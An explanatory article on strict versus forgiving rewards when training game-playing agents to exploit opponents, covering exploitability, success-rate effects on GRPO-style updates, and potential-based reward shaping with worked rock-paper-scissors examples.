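# Strict and forgiving rewards in training game-playing agents to exploit opponents

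## What it means to exploit an opponent, and what makes a reward strict or forgiving

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Researchers have long used games to develop the method because games have clear rules and definite results. Most game-playing agents train to play well against anybody, but an exploiter trains to find and use the weaknesses of a particular opponent or set of opponents.

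Anyone training an agent to exploit an opponent must decide which results to reward. The agent earns a strict reward only for a result near the best available, such as a win or a large margin, but it earns a forgiving reward for weak results too, such as a draw, a small gain or a partial step. The two kinds of reward can spoil training in opposite ways, and explaining how requires a few ideas from game theory and one very small game.

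### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, gives the probability of each move in every situation the player can recognise. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a strategy, and so is choosing each move at random with probability one third. The payoffs here are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

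A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Someone who plays this way averages 0 a round against any opponent. The value of the game is the average payoff when both players play the equilibrium, which here is also 0.

Now suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so it earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Rock wins a quarter and loses a quarter, so it averages 0, while scissors wins a quarter and loses half, so it averages −0.25. The equilibrium player, who mixes all three equally, still averages 0, so it stays safe but gains nothing from the opponent's poor play.

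The best response to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against it, which here is "always paper". A strategy's exploitability is how much a best response earns against it beyond the value of the game, so the half-rock strategy has an exploitability of 0.25 a round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the exploitability of a set of strategies, one for each player, as the players' average shortfall. A player's shortfall is the value of the game minus what that player's strategy earns against its worst-case opponent. If both sides played half rock, each shortfall would be 0.25, so the average would also be 0.25.

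A best response to one opponent can do badly against others. "Always paper" is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round to one who always plays scissors. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested fixed strategies like this one in 1,000-round games against 43 hand-written programs, most of them built for competitions in the early 2000s. "Always paper" lost about 614 points a game on average and about 999 to its worst opponent, while uniform random play averaged 0. The best of the programs, Greenberg, averaged +288 and lost no more than about 4 points a game to any other program in the set, so a program can exploit others and still be hard to exploit, at least within a known population.

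Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring this difficulty by how much training an exploiter needs.

An exact best response is infeasible to compute in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10^160 decision points. Researchers instead train an exploiter, whose winnings give a lower bound on the target's true exploitability. If the exploiter learns poorly, for example because its reward was badly chosen, the target will seem less exploitable than it is.

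### Frozen opponents and learning opponents

A common way to train an agent to play paper is to start it with equal probabilities for all three moves. After each move, the agent compares its reward with a baseline, typically an average of its recent rewards. It then makes the move a little more likely if the reward was above the baseline and a little less likely if it was below. Against the half-rock opponent, paper's average reward is 0.25 above the starting baseline and scissors' is 0.25 below, so over many rounds the agent shifts towards paper. Group-relative training, a variant that grew out of work on language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

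This works because the half-rock opponent never changes its strategy, so playing against it is like playing a slot machine with three levers that pay 0, +0.25 and −0.25 on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the general result that when every other player's strategy is fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process. This is the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, defined by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward. The consequences of each of the learner's actions are averaged over the moves the others might make, weighted by how often they make them. The best policy in this process is a best response to the other players. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) relies on the same step for a seven-player board game.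 With six players fixed, their moves act as chance events, and any single-agent algorithm can train the seventh.

A frozen opponent is one whose strategy does not change while the learner trains, though it can still react to the learner's moves. For example, Copybot, one of the programs in the rock-paper-scissors collection, always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's previous move. Because this rule never changes, a learner that remembers its own last move can win every round after the first. If it last played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. Garrido-Merchán treats whatever a frozen opponent remembers as part of the state of the environment. If the learner cannot observe that memory, it has only partial information, which makes the problem harder, but it is still a single-agent problem.

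In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Solly for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. To estimate how exploitable Solly was, they saved copies of it at various points in its training and trained a separate exploiter against each one for a million steps. Because each copy was fixed, a small network was enough to exploit it, and a network with layers four times as large did no better. In the three-player game, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round, the exploiters averaged about 1.0 against a very early copy and about 0.25 against later ones. These averages are also lower bounds on how exploitable the copies were.

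Freezing the opponent has a practical drawback, since training needs an enormous number of games and the opponent has to move in all of them. The Diplomacy researchers' full agent ran a search before every move, so training against it took too much computation. They exploited a faster, weaker imitation of it instead.

The argument fails if the opponent also learns. As the learner moves to paper, the half-rock player can do better by moving to scissors. Once the opponent plays scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper earns −0.25 and rock earns +0.25, so what the learner had found out about paper is now wrong. The learner switches to rock, the opponent switches to paper, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, the transition probabilities and rewards now vary over time, stored experience comes from a pair of strategies no longer in use, and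 the usual guarantees of convergence do not apply.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponent changes as it learns. Solly trained that way and became much harder to exploit, so losing a guarantee doesn't mean training will fail. But the changing opponent does make the reward a poor guide to progress. Garrido-Merchán reports a calculation for a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) in which two learners moved steadily away from equilibrium over 2,000 steps while their average reward stayed at zero.

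### Timing, pass mark and aim

When the opponent is frozen, the designer largely controls the reward and must decide when it arrives, how good a result has to be to earn it, and whether it measures the real aim or a stand-in. These are three separate choices, but discussions of reward design often conflate the first two, usually by using the word "sparse" for both.

A reward's timing is whether it comes at the end of the game or during play. A dense reward comes at many points during the game.

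The pass mark is the lowest result that earns a reward, and the success rate is the share of a learner's attempts that reach it. A high pass mark makes a reward strict and a low one makes it forgiving. Some rewards have more than two levels. For example, the chess scoring that Timbers and colleagues use gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This reward is fairly forgiving, and it comes late because it is given only at the end of the game.

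All four combinations of timing and pass mark are possible in a 1,000-round match against the half-rock opponent. A reward for each round won is dense and strict. A reward for each round won or drawn is dense and forgiving. A single payment at the end for finishing at least 1 point ahead is late and forgiving, and a single payment for finishing at least 200 points ahead is late and strict. Simple probability gives the success rates of four ways of playing. ("Half paper" means paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter each.)

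| | Random play | Always rock | Half paper | Always paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over 1,000 rounds | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 250 |
| Success rate: each round, win | 33% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Success rate: each round, win or draw | 67% | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| Success rate: at the end, ahead by 1 or more | 49% | 49% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Success rate: at the end, ahead by 200 or more | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 97% |

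A reward is sparse, in the sense that matters for learning, if it is the same in nearly every attempt, so the learner rarely gets any information from it. For a beginner playing at random, the 200-point reward is sparse and the 1-point reward is not, although both arrive at the same moment. A dense reward can also give the learner little information. walkinglabs' *reward design*, a page of course notes, gives the example of balancing a pole, where a reward comes at every step but the push that caused the pole to fall may have come dozens of steps earlier.

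The designer's remaining choice is what the reward measures. In the rock-paper-scissors match, the aim is to gain points, and the designer could reward those directly, with no pass mark. In other games, the obvious number to reward is not the aim. A half-point win in Go counts as much as a rout, so a reward for the size of the margin would be a stand-in for winning. Stand-ins can be useful because they often give the learner feedback earlier, but a learner can also score well on one without achieving the real aim. Suppose the designer rewards the learner for correctly guessing the half-rock opponent's next move, since exploiting an opponent requires anticipating it. The best guess is always "rock", which is right half the time, and a learner can earn the most this reward allows while playing scissors and losing.

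Designers often create a shaped reward by adding terms to the game's own reward to guide learning. Some added terms provably leave the best strategy unchanged, though others can change it. A shaped reward can be strict or forgiving, and it can arrive at any time, so an experiment that compares "sparse" with "shaped" rewards may have changed when the reward arrives, how strict it is and what it rewards at once.

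### How each kind of reward fails

A strict reward fails by giving the learner nothing to learn from. With the 200-point pass mark, a learner that starts by playing at random has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing any one match. In practice every match earns 0, so no match stands out from the average and training does not change the agent's strategy. Partial progress does not help, because a learner that has reached the half-paper strategy gains 62.5 points a match, a quarter of what is available, and still has a less than one-in-a-million chance of passing. How much a learner can learn from such a reward depends on its success rate, which here is effectively zero. Learning therefore stalls however weak the opponent is, and the stalled exploiter looks just like one whose opponent has no weaknesses.

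With a forgiving reward, the learner learns but stops too early at a weak shortcut, a strategy that earns the training reward but gains much less from the opponent than a best response would. Rewarding each round won or drawn can cause this. Rock and paper both avoid defeat in 75% of rounds, so a learner that settles on "always rock" earns as much reward as any strategy can but gains nothing from the opponent. The 1-point pass mark is less extreme, since playing more paper always slightly raises the chance of passing. But the half-paper strategy already passes in 99 matches out of 100, and moving from there to "always paper" would quadruple the points gained while raising the success rate by only about one percentage point. A designer watching only the reward would see a curve close to its ceiling and could easily think training was finished.

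## How the success rate governs what a learner can learn

When a reward is 1 for reaching the pass mark and 0 otherwise, stalling and settling for a weak shortcut have the same cause. The learner improves by comparing attempts that passed with attempts that failed, so it needs both. Its success rate, usually written p, determines how often it gets each.

### The wait for a success and the size of an update

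Suppose a learner keeps the same strategy until it first passes. Each attempt passes with probability p, and a failure leaves the learner where it started, so the expected number of attempts W satisfies W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. A learner that passes one attempt in five needs five attempts on average, while a random player facing the 200-point mark in rock-paper-scissors would need more than a trillion matches. Assuming a fixed strategy is fair because training on nothing but zeros does not change it. Davis and Recht (2025) make the same point about language models in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, arguing that no policy-gradient method can make progress if neither the model nor its designers can produce a correct answer.

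Once some attempts pass, the variance of the reward matters. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so both average p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance is 0 for a learner that always fails or always passes and peaks at 0.25 for one that passes half the time.

The variance also appears in the learner's update. Policy-gradient methods adjust the learner's parameters, the numbers that determine its strategy, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Here the average reward is p, so that direction is the gradient of p. Calculating it requires the score vector of an attempt, which lists how fast the logarithm of the attempt's probability rises as each parameter rises. Moving the parameters along this vector makes the attempt more likely. The score vector is unrelated to the game's score. Against a frozen opponent, only the learner's moves contribute to it,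 because the opponent's probabilities do not depend on the learner's parameters.

The derivation has three steps:

1. The success rate p is the sum of the probabilities of all passing attempts. The gradient of a probability is that probability times its score vector, so the gradient of p is pa, where a is the average score vector of passing attempts.
2. The probabilities of all attempts sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to 0. If b is the average score vector of failing attempts, then pa + (1 − p)b = 0.
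3. It follows that a = (1 − p)(a − b), so the gradient of p is p(1 − p)(a − b).

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the same expression by subtracting a group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. In this expression, p(1 − p) scales a − b, the contrast between what the learner does when it passes and what it does when it fails. For the same contrast, a learner that passes 1% of its attempts gets an update about 25 times smaller than one that passes half of them. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) cites a proof by Bae and colleagues that the variance also sets a lower bound on the expected improvement.

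Rare successes make the update noisy as well as small. Decugis and colleagues estimate that the variance of the measured gradient grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) for a fixed number of attempts. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that if only one attempt in a group passes, that attempt is the learner's only example of success, so any bad moves in it become more likely along with the good ones.

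### Groups without a signal

Group-relative training makes the problem at both extremes easy to see. If all G attempts in a group pass, or all G fail, every reward equals the group's average, so no attempt becomes more or less likely. For independent attempts the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term is the chance that all pass and the second the chance that all fail. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group contributes a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the learner's parameters. The only thing that can still move the learner is a KL penalty, an optional extra term that pulls it back towards its starting strategy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

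Larger groups are more likely to provide a signal. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of 8 provide no signal, compared with about 4% of groups of 64, but each larger group requires eight times as many attempts. Some training systems discard groups with no signal and play more games until they have enough groups containing both successes and failures. This keeps the discarded groups out of the update, but the learner still has to play the games in them.

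The average success rate can also hide the problem. Suppose an exploiter trains against ten opponents, always passing against five and always failing against the others. Its average success rate is 50%, which looks ideal, but every group is silent. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that when success rates vary between tasks, the share of silent groups is never lower than the average success rate would imply. In one of their language-model training runs, 69% of groups of four were silent.

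Nie and colleagues recommend comparing each reward with a fixed reference of one half instead of the group's average, so that a pass always counts as +1 and a failure as −1. When every attempt in a group fails, the update makes all of them less likely, which shifts probability towards things the learner has not just tried. However, the average update is still proportional to the gradient of p, so it remains tiny when successes are very rare. When every attempt passes, the update makes those same attempts more likely, so it does not push a learner away from a weak shortcut.

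### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known form of group-relative training, also divides by the group's standard deviation after subtracting the group's average. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G attempts pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the resulting update is exactly the standard deviation times the contrast between the group's passing and failing attempts. Without the division, the update is the square of the standard deviation times the same contrast.

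Since the standard deviation is never more than one half, dividing by it always enlarges the update, most of all in lopsided groups. When one attempt in 8 passes, the multiplier rises from about 0.11 to about 0.33, whereas when four in 8 pass, it rises only from 0.25 to 0.5. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds a factor of nearly 3 for a single pass in a group of 8, and up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. When all attempts pass or all fail, the standard deviation is 0, and by convention the update stays at 0.

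In very large groups, the division replaces p(1 − p) with its square root, which makes the update about ten times larger at a success rate of 1%. Small groups fall well short because many are silent. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a success rate of 5%, groups of 8 produce only 54% of the update that the large-group formula predicts, and reaching 95% takes groups of 69. At a success rate of 50%, groups of 11 are enough. In their simulation of 6,000 artificial tasks, the predicted share of silent groups matched the measured share almost perfectly, although each task was little more than a coin flip with an adjustable bias.

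Davis and Recht show that dividing by the standard deviation also changes the learner's objective, from the success rate p to arcsin(√p) in the limit of large groups. Because arcsin(√p) rises with p, an exploiter facing one frozen opponent has the same best strategies under either objective, and the division changes only how fast it learns at each success rate. With several opponents, the division also gives more weight to those that the learner almost always or almost never beats.

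### An illustration with an opponent that copies

In this illustration, a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a frozen opponent that always copies the learner's previous move. The ten rounds after the opening round are scored. The figures come from exact calculation, and nobody has run the example as an experiment.

In each round, the learner can win by playing the move that beats its own last move, draw by repeating its last move, or lose by playing the move that its last move beats. The best response is to play the winning move every time, which wins all ten rounds. Repeating one move draws all ten.

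A learner that picks moves at random wins, draws or loses each round with equal probability, so the ten rounds have 3^10 = 59,049 equally likely sequences of results. The learner wins at least 8 rounds in 201 of these (180 with exactly eight wins, 20 with nine and 1 with ten) and at least 5 rounds in 12,585. It finishes level in 8,953. The remaining 50,096 split evenly between finishing ahead and finishing behind, so it finishes level or ahead in 34,001. Dividing by 59,049 gives the success rates in the first row of the table.

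| | Win at least 8 | Win at least 5 | Do not finish behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random learner: success rate | 0.34% | 21% | 58% |
| Random learner: expected wait for a first success | 294 attempts | 4.7 attempts | 1.7 attempts |
| Random learner: groups of 8 without a signal | 97% | 15% | 1% |
| Learner winning 70% of rounds: success rate | 38% | 95% | 95% or more |
| Learner winning 70% of rounds: groups of 8 without a signal | 2% | 68% | 68% or more |
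| Repeating one move: success rate | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Best response: success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a random learner, only about one group in 37 is mixed under "win at least 8". Discarding the others would therefore mean playing about 297 attempts for each useful group, almost the same as the expected number needed for a single success.

Suppose the learner has one adjustable preference for each option and chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its preference. Each option's entry in the score vector is then the number of times the learner chose it minus the number expected. A random learner's attempts that pass "win at least 8" contain 8.1 winning moves on average, while its failing attempts contain 3.3. For "win at least 5", the averages are 5.5 and 2.8. The difference is larger under the strict mark, 4.8 against 2.7, but that mark's variance is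 only about 0.003, compared with about 0.17 for "win at least 5". Multiplying the difference by the variance gives a gradient towards the winning move of 0.016 for "win at least 8" and 0.46 for "win at least 5", which is about 28 times as large.

Dividing by the standard deviation would cut that ratio to about 4 in very large groups, but only to about 22 in groups of 8. The division cannot help a group in which nothing passed, which is the case for 97% of groups under the strict mark.

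Among marks of the form "win at least N", "win at least 4" gives a random learner the strongest training signal. The learner passes it about 44% of the time, which fits the rule that a success rate near one half is best. Decugis and colleagues likewise got their best results in training language models by emphasising tasks with success rates between 30% and 50%.

The middle mark becomes less useful as the learner improves. A learner that wins 70% of rounds passes "win at least 5" about 95% of the time, so 68% of its groups of 8 give no signal, even though it still loses or draws three rounds in ten. The same learner passes "win at least 8" only 38% of the time. That strict mark was nearly useless at the start, but it now gives a signal in 98% of groups and pushes about 3.6 times as hard as the middle one. It starts to push harder than the middle mark when the learner wins about 60% of rounds.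 This reversal is the basic argument for raising the pass mark as a learner improves.

The "do not finish behind" reward fails differently. Repeating one move never finishes behind, and neither does the best response, so both earn full marks in every attempt. If a learner always repeats one move, all the attempts in each group earn the same reward, which gives it no training signal to change its strategy. It keeps repeating that move and gains nothing from an opponent that it could beat in every round.

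Not every learner under the forgiving mark ends up repeating. A random learner's passing attempts contain 4.2 winning moves, 3.4 repeated moves and 2.4 losing moves on average, and its failing attempts contain 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6. The first updates therefore shift probability from losing moves to winning ones and barely change the probability of repeated moves. But these shifts shrink as the losing moves disappear, and any mixture of winning and repeated moves always passes. A learner that wins half its rounds and draws the rest already earns the full reward, though it scores only half the available points.

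The learner's starting habits matter a good deal. Take a learner that repeats its last move 90% of the time and plays each of the other options 5% of the time. It passes "do not finish behind" in about 72% of attempts. The update strengthens its preferences for repeating and for the winning move by almost equal amounts, at the expense of the losing move, so it keeps repeating far more often than it plays the winning move. Switching to a stricter reward at this stage would not help, since a learner with those habits wins at least 5 rounds only about once in 16,000 attempts. Training with a forgiving reward can therefore leave a learner with habits that almost never earn a stricter one.

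### Why a pass mark cannot rank the strategies that pass

The tie between repeating and winning is a case of a general result. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a model that samples outputs from a probability distribution and a checker that marks each output 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). He proves that a distribution earns the maximum average reward of 1 exactly when all its probability is on passing outputs. A model that always produces the same passing output therefore earns as much as one that spreads its probability over every passing output.

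Dymetman's proof is about language models, but it requires only that the set of outputs be countable. The possible attempts in a finite game are countable, so the result also applies to an exploiter playing a frozen opponent. Once a weak shortcut passes every time, it scores the same as the best response, and neither more training nor larger groups can change that. Rescaling doesn't help either, because the arcsine objective, like any other function of the success rate p alone, gives equal values to two strategies that both have p = 1.

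A KL penalty breaks the tie between passing behaviours by favouring the one closest to what the learner did before training, regardless of how well it exploits the opponent. Dymetman shows that any penalty of positive weight gives a single best distribution. As the weight shrinks towards zero, this distribution approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to its passing outputs with their relative probabilities unchanged.

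In the copying game, the filtered version of a random learner would reproduce the attempts in which a random learner did not finish behind. Those average 4.2 wins and 2.4 losses, a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 10. For the learner that starts by repeating 90% of the time, the filtered version gains only about half a point. These would be the ideal results of training with a very light penalty and a forgiving pass mark, and both are far from a best response. Under "win at least 8", by contrast, every passing attempt gains at least 6 points, so the flat region remains but every strategy in it is strong.

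Real learners may not reach the filtered model, because reproducing it can require coordinating choices across a whole attempt, which a learner with limited memory may be unable to do. In the copying game, for example, a learner that remembers only its last move cannot adjust its play to the score. Dymetman argues that in such cases a very light penalty drives training towards a few passing outputs that are easy to produce, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

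Dymetman's example is small enough to calculate exactly. A model writes sequences of three symbols, each chosen from three, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The trained model sees only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it cannot check directly whether the last symbol matches the first. With a fairly light penalty, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. With a penalty half as heavy, it put 97% on just one of them. The same limited model came much closer to the filtered model when Dymetman trained it to match that model directly, using either of two measures of distance, than it did under the light penalty. When he gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, training with a light penalty still collapsed onto few outputs, though starting from a solution found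 under a heavier penalty greatly reduced the problem.

All nine passing sequences in this example are equally good, so it shows a bias towards sequences that are easy to produce, not towards weak ones. In games, a strategy can be both easy to produce and weak. Repeating one move against the copying opponent is about the simplest strategy, and it is worthless. If such a strategy meets the pass mark, the collapse that Dymetman describes would tend to favour it over a more complicated one that earns more.

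The tie is exact only if the shortcut passes every time. Where luck affects the result, a stronger strategy usually passes slightly more often than a weaker one, so improving still earns some extra reward, though it can be very little. For example, when the half-paper strategy plays the half-rock opponent under the 1-point mark, only about 8% of its groups of 8 contain a failure that the learner can learn from.

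## Which added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

If a beginner almost never earns the reward, the designer can keep the pass mark and add terms that reward progress towards it. But the learner may then pursue the extra terms instead of the game. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms a designer can add to any single-agent problem without changing the best strategy.

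### Scoring positions and cancelling the scores

The method starts with a potential, written Φ, which gives every position in the game a number. The designer can choose these numbers freely, though they guide the learner better if good positions score higher than bad ones. Whenever play moves from a position s to the next position s′, the learner receives an added term on top of the game's own reward:

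F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the learner's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 of its full value. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the added term is the change in potential.

Suppose a game passes through positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final position s_N. The added terms, discounted for when they arrive, come to

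[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. The terms for all positions between s₀ and s_N cancel this way, leaving γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the designer gives final positions a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains.

All attempts from the same starting position therefore lose the same amount of reward. Each strategy's average reward falls by that amount, so a strategy that averaged 3 points more than another still does. Klassen (2016) points out in a set of slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this holds for every strategy, so one that is nearly the best with the added terms is just as close to the best without them. The cancellation also works from the middle of a game. The reward still to come from position s falls by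 Φ(s) whichever move the learner makes, so the moves available there keep the same ranking.

### A four-round example

As an example, a learner plays four scored rounds against the opponent that copies the learner's previous move, so the learner can choose to win, draw or lose each round. It receives a reward of 10 at the end if it has won at least three rounds, and 0 otherwise. The potential starts at 2, rises by 2 with each win, and is 0 once the fourth round is over. The discount factor is 0.9.

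| | Win all four | Win two, draw two | Draw all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, from start to finish | 2, 4, 6, 8, 0 | 2, 4, 6, 6, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Added term in each round | +1.6, +1.4, +1.2, −8 | +1.6, +1.4, −0.6, −6 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −2 |
| The same terms, discounted | +1.6, +1.26, +0.972, −5.832 | +1.6, +1.26, −0.486, −4.374 | −0.2, −0.18, −0.162, −1.458 |
| Sum of the discounted terms | −2 | −2 | −2 |
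| Game's own reward, discounted | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.29 | −2 | −2 |

Potential-based shaping changes when the agent receives the reward but not how strict the reward is. With the added terms, the agent gets +1.6 immediately for winning the first round and −0.2 for drawing it, whereas the game's own reward is 0 until the last round. Four wins still beat four draws by 7.29, the same margin as without the added terms.

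Potential-based terms therefore help a learner only if it evaluates its moves one by one, rather than using only the total reward for a whole attempt. In group-relative training, every attempt from the same start loses the same 2 points. The group's average also falls by 2, so each attempt's difference from the average is unchanged, and a group in which every attempt failed still gives no signal.

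Added rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged also cannot fix a reward that is too forgiving. Under "do not finish behind", repeating one move earns the same reward as the best response, and the two still tie after shaping.

Q-learning is one method that judges moves individually. It estimates the future reward for each move in each position and corrects that estimate after every step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding potential-based terms to a Q-learner's rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its starting estimates instead. The potential is therefore a first guess about which positions are good, which the learner can correct through experience.

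The ideal potential for each position is the reward that the best strategy would earn from there onwards. Klassen notes that this potential makes learning easy, because the best achievable future reward becomes 0 everywhere and the learner need only look one step ahead. The designer of an exploiter has to approximate these values, though, because they are the rewards earned by the best response that training is supposed to find. Ng and colleagues approximated them in a grid world where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential.

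### Bonuses the learner can collect again and again

Many bonuses that seem natural in games do not have this form. Suppose a win is worth 20 points and the designer adds 1 point for every square captured, with no deduction when the opponent takes a square back. The learner can win in ten moves by capturing a new square on each. But this frozen opponent always retakes one particular border square, so the learner can also capture that square on every second move until the game reaches its limit of 200 moves. Without discounting, the choices are worth:

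- 30 points for winning at once (10 captures and the win)
- 100 points for recapturing the border square until the limit, without winning
- 125 points for recapturing it for 190 moves and then winning in the last ten

An agent that never wins earns more than three times as much as one that wins promptly. Winning at the last moment earns even more, but an agent that has settled on recapturing must give up steady points to look for a win it may never have seen.

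With a smaller bonus, endless recapturing can still beat a prompt win if the game is long enough. At 0.1 points a capture, the prompt win is worth 21 and endless recapturing 10, but if the limit were 2,000 moves, recapturing would be worth 100. Discounting doesn't reliably solve the problem either. With the original bonus and γ = 0.99, recapturing is worth about 44 and the prompt win about 28. With γ = 0.9, recapturing is worth only about 5 and the prompt win about 14, but the learner then gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen moves away.

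The potential-based version sets Φ to the number of squares the learner holds. The learner gains a point when it captures a square, loses it when the opponent retakes the square, and loses a point for each square it still holds at the end. If there is no discounting and the learner starts with no squares, recapturing until the limit now earns 0 and winning earns 20, as in the game itself.

Learners do find such loops. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards a goal and not penalised for driving away, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step earns −1, a step towards the goal earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of +1, so repeating them for a little over 200 steps earns more than reaching the goal. With a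 potential that rises by 3 for each step closer, the step back loses an extra 3 and the total becomes −2. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, collect other cases, including a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

A bonus without the potential form doesn't always do harm. For example, the Minimax Exploiter, an agent trained to beat a frozen opponent, learns from a reward that isn't guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged.

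### Frozen opponents, learning opponents and equilibria

When the opponent is frozen, the learner faces a single-agent problem, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies directly. Adding potential-based reward terms leaves the best response to that opponent unchanged.

When the opponent also learns, there is no fixed best strategy to preserve, so the results concern Nash equilibria instead. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based terms leave the set of equilibria unchanged. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. As in the frozen case, potential-based terms do not change the best response to any fixed set of strategies, so they neither remove nor add equilibria. This holds however many players receive the extra terms.

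Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result by another method, for multi-step games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Each player can have a different potential. They also proved the converse, that any added term without the potential form changes the equilibrium in at least one game. Ng and colleagues had already shown the converse for a single agent.

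Their proof builds such a game from two routes between the same positions. Suppose that, with no discounting, a direct route collects a bonus of 1 and a detour collects 3. Bonuses derived from a potential could not differ in this way, because their total depends only on where a route starts and ends. If the game itself gives a reward of 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the direct route is better by 1. Adding the bonuses brings the totals to 2 for the direct route and 3 for the detour, so the detour becomes better. The converse concerns only what can happen in some game, so a designer who knows a particular game well may still be able to show that a particular bonus is harmless there.

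Keeping the equilibria the same doesn't determine which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learners in a coordination game. The first player chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one, on which the players earn 10 if their next moves match and lose 10 if they don't. They ran each version of the experiment 100 times for 100,000 games.

Without shaping, the learners settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured the mismatch lowered it to 0%. In the second case, the learners settled on the safe route rather than the mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. They did so after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 without shaping, so faster convergence did not mean a better result.

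Devlin and Kudenko then tried a bonus that was not potential-based, which gave 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for reaching the mismatch. Mismatching now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching earned 20 and the safe route earned 9, and the learners converged on mismatching.

A bad potential can therefore do permanent damage when several players learn, but a learner facing a frozen opponent can recover if it explores enough. The theorem for learning players also does not guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Even if they do, an exploiter may not benefit, because an equilibrium strategy may gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes.

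### Final positions and matching discount factors

The cancellation leaves γ^N Φ(s_N), the potential of the final position, and the guarantee depends on that term being zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. A learner can end the game in one of two positions. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the added terms, and a starting potential of 0, the total is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the learner prefers the first, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

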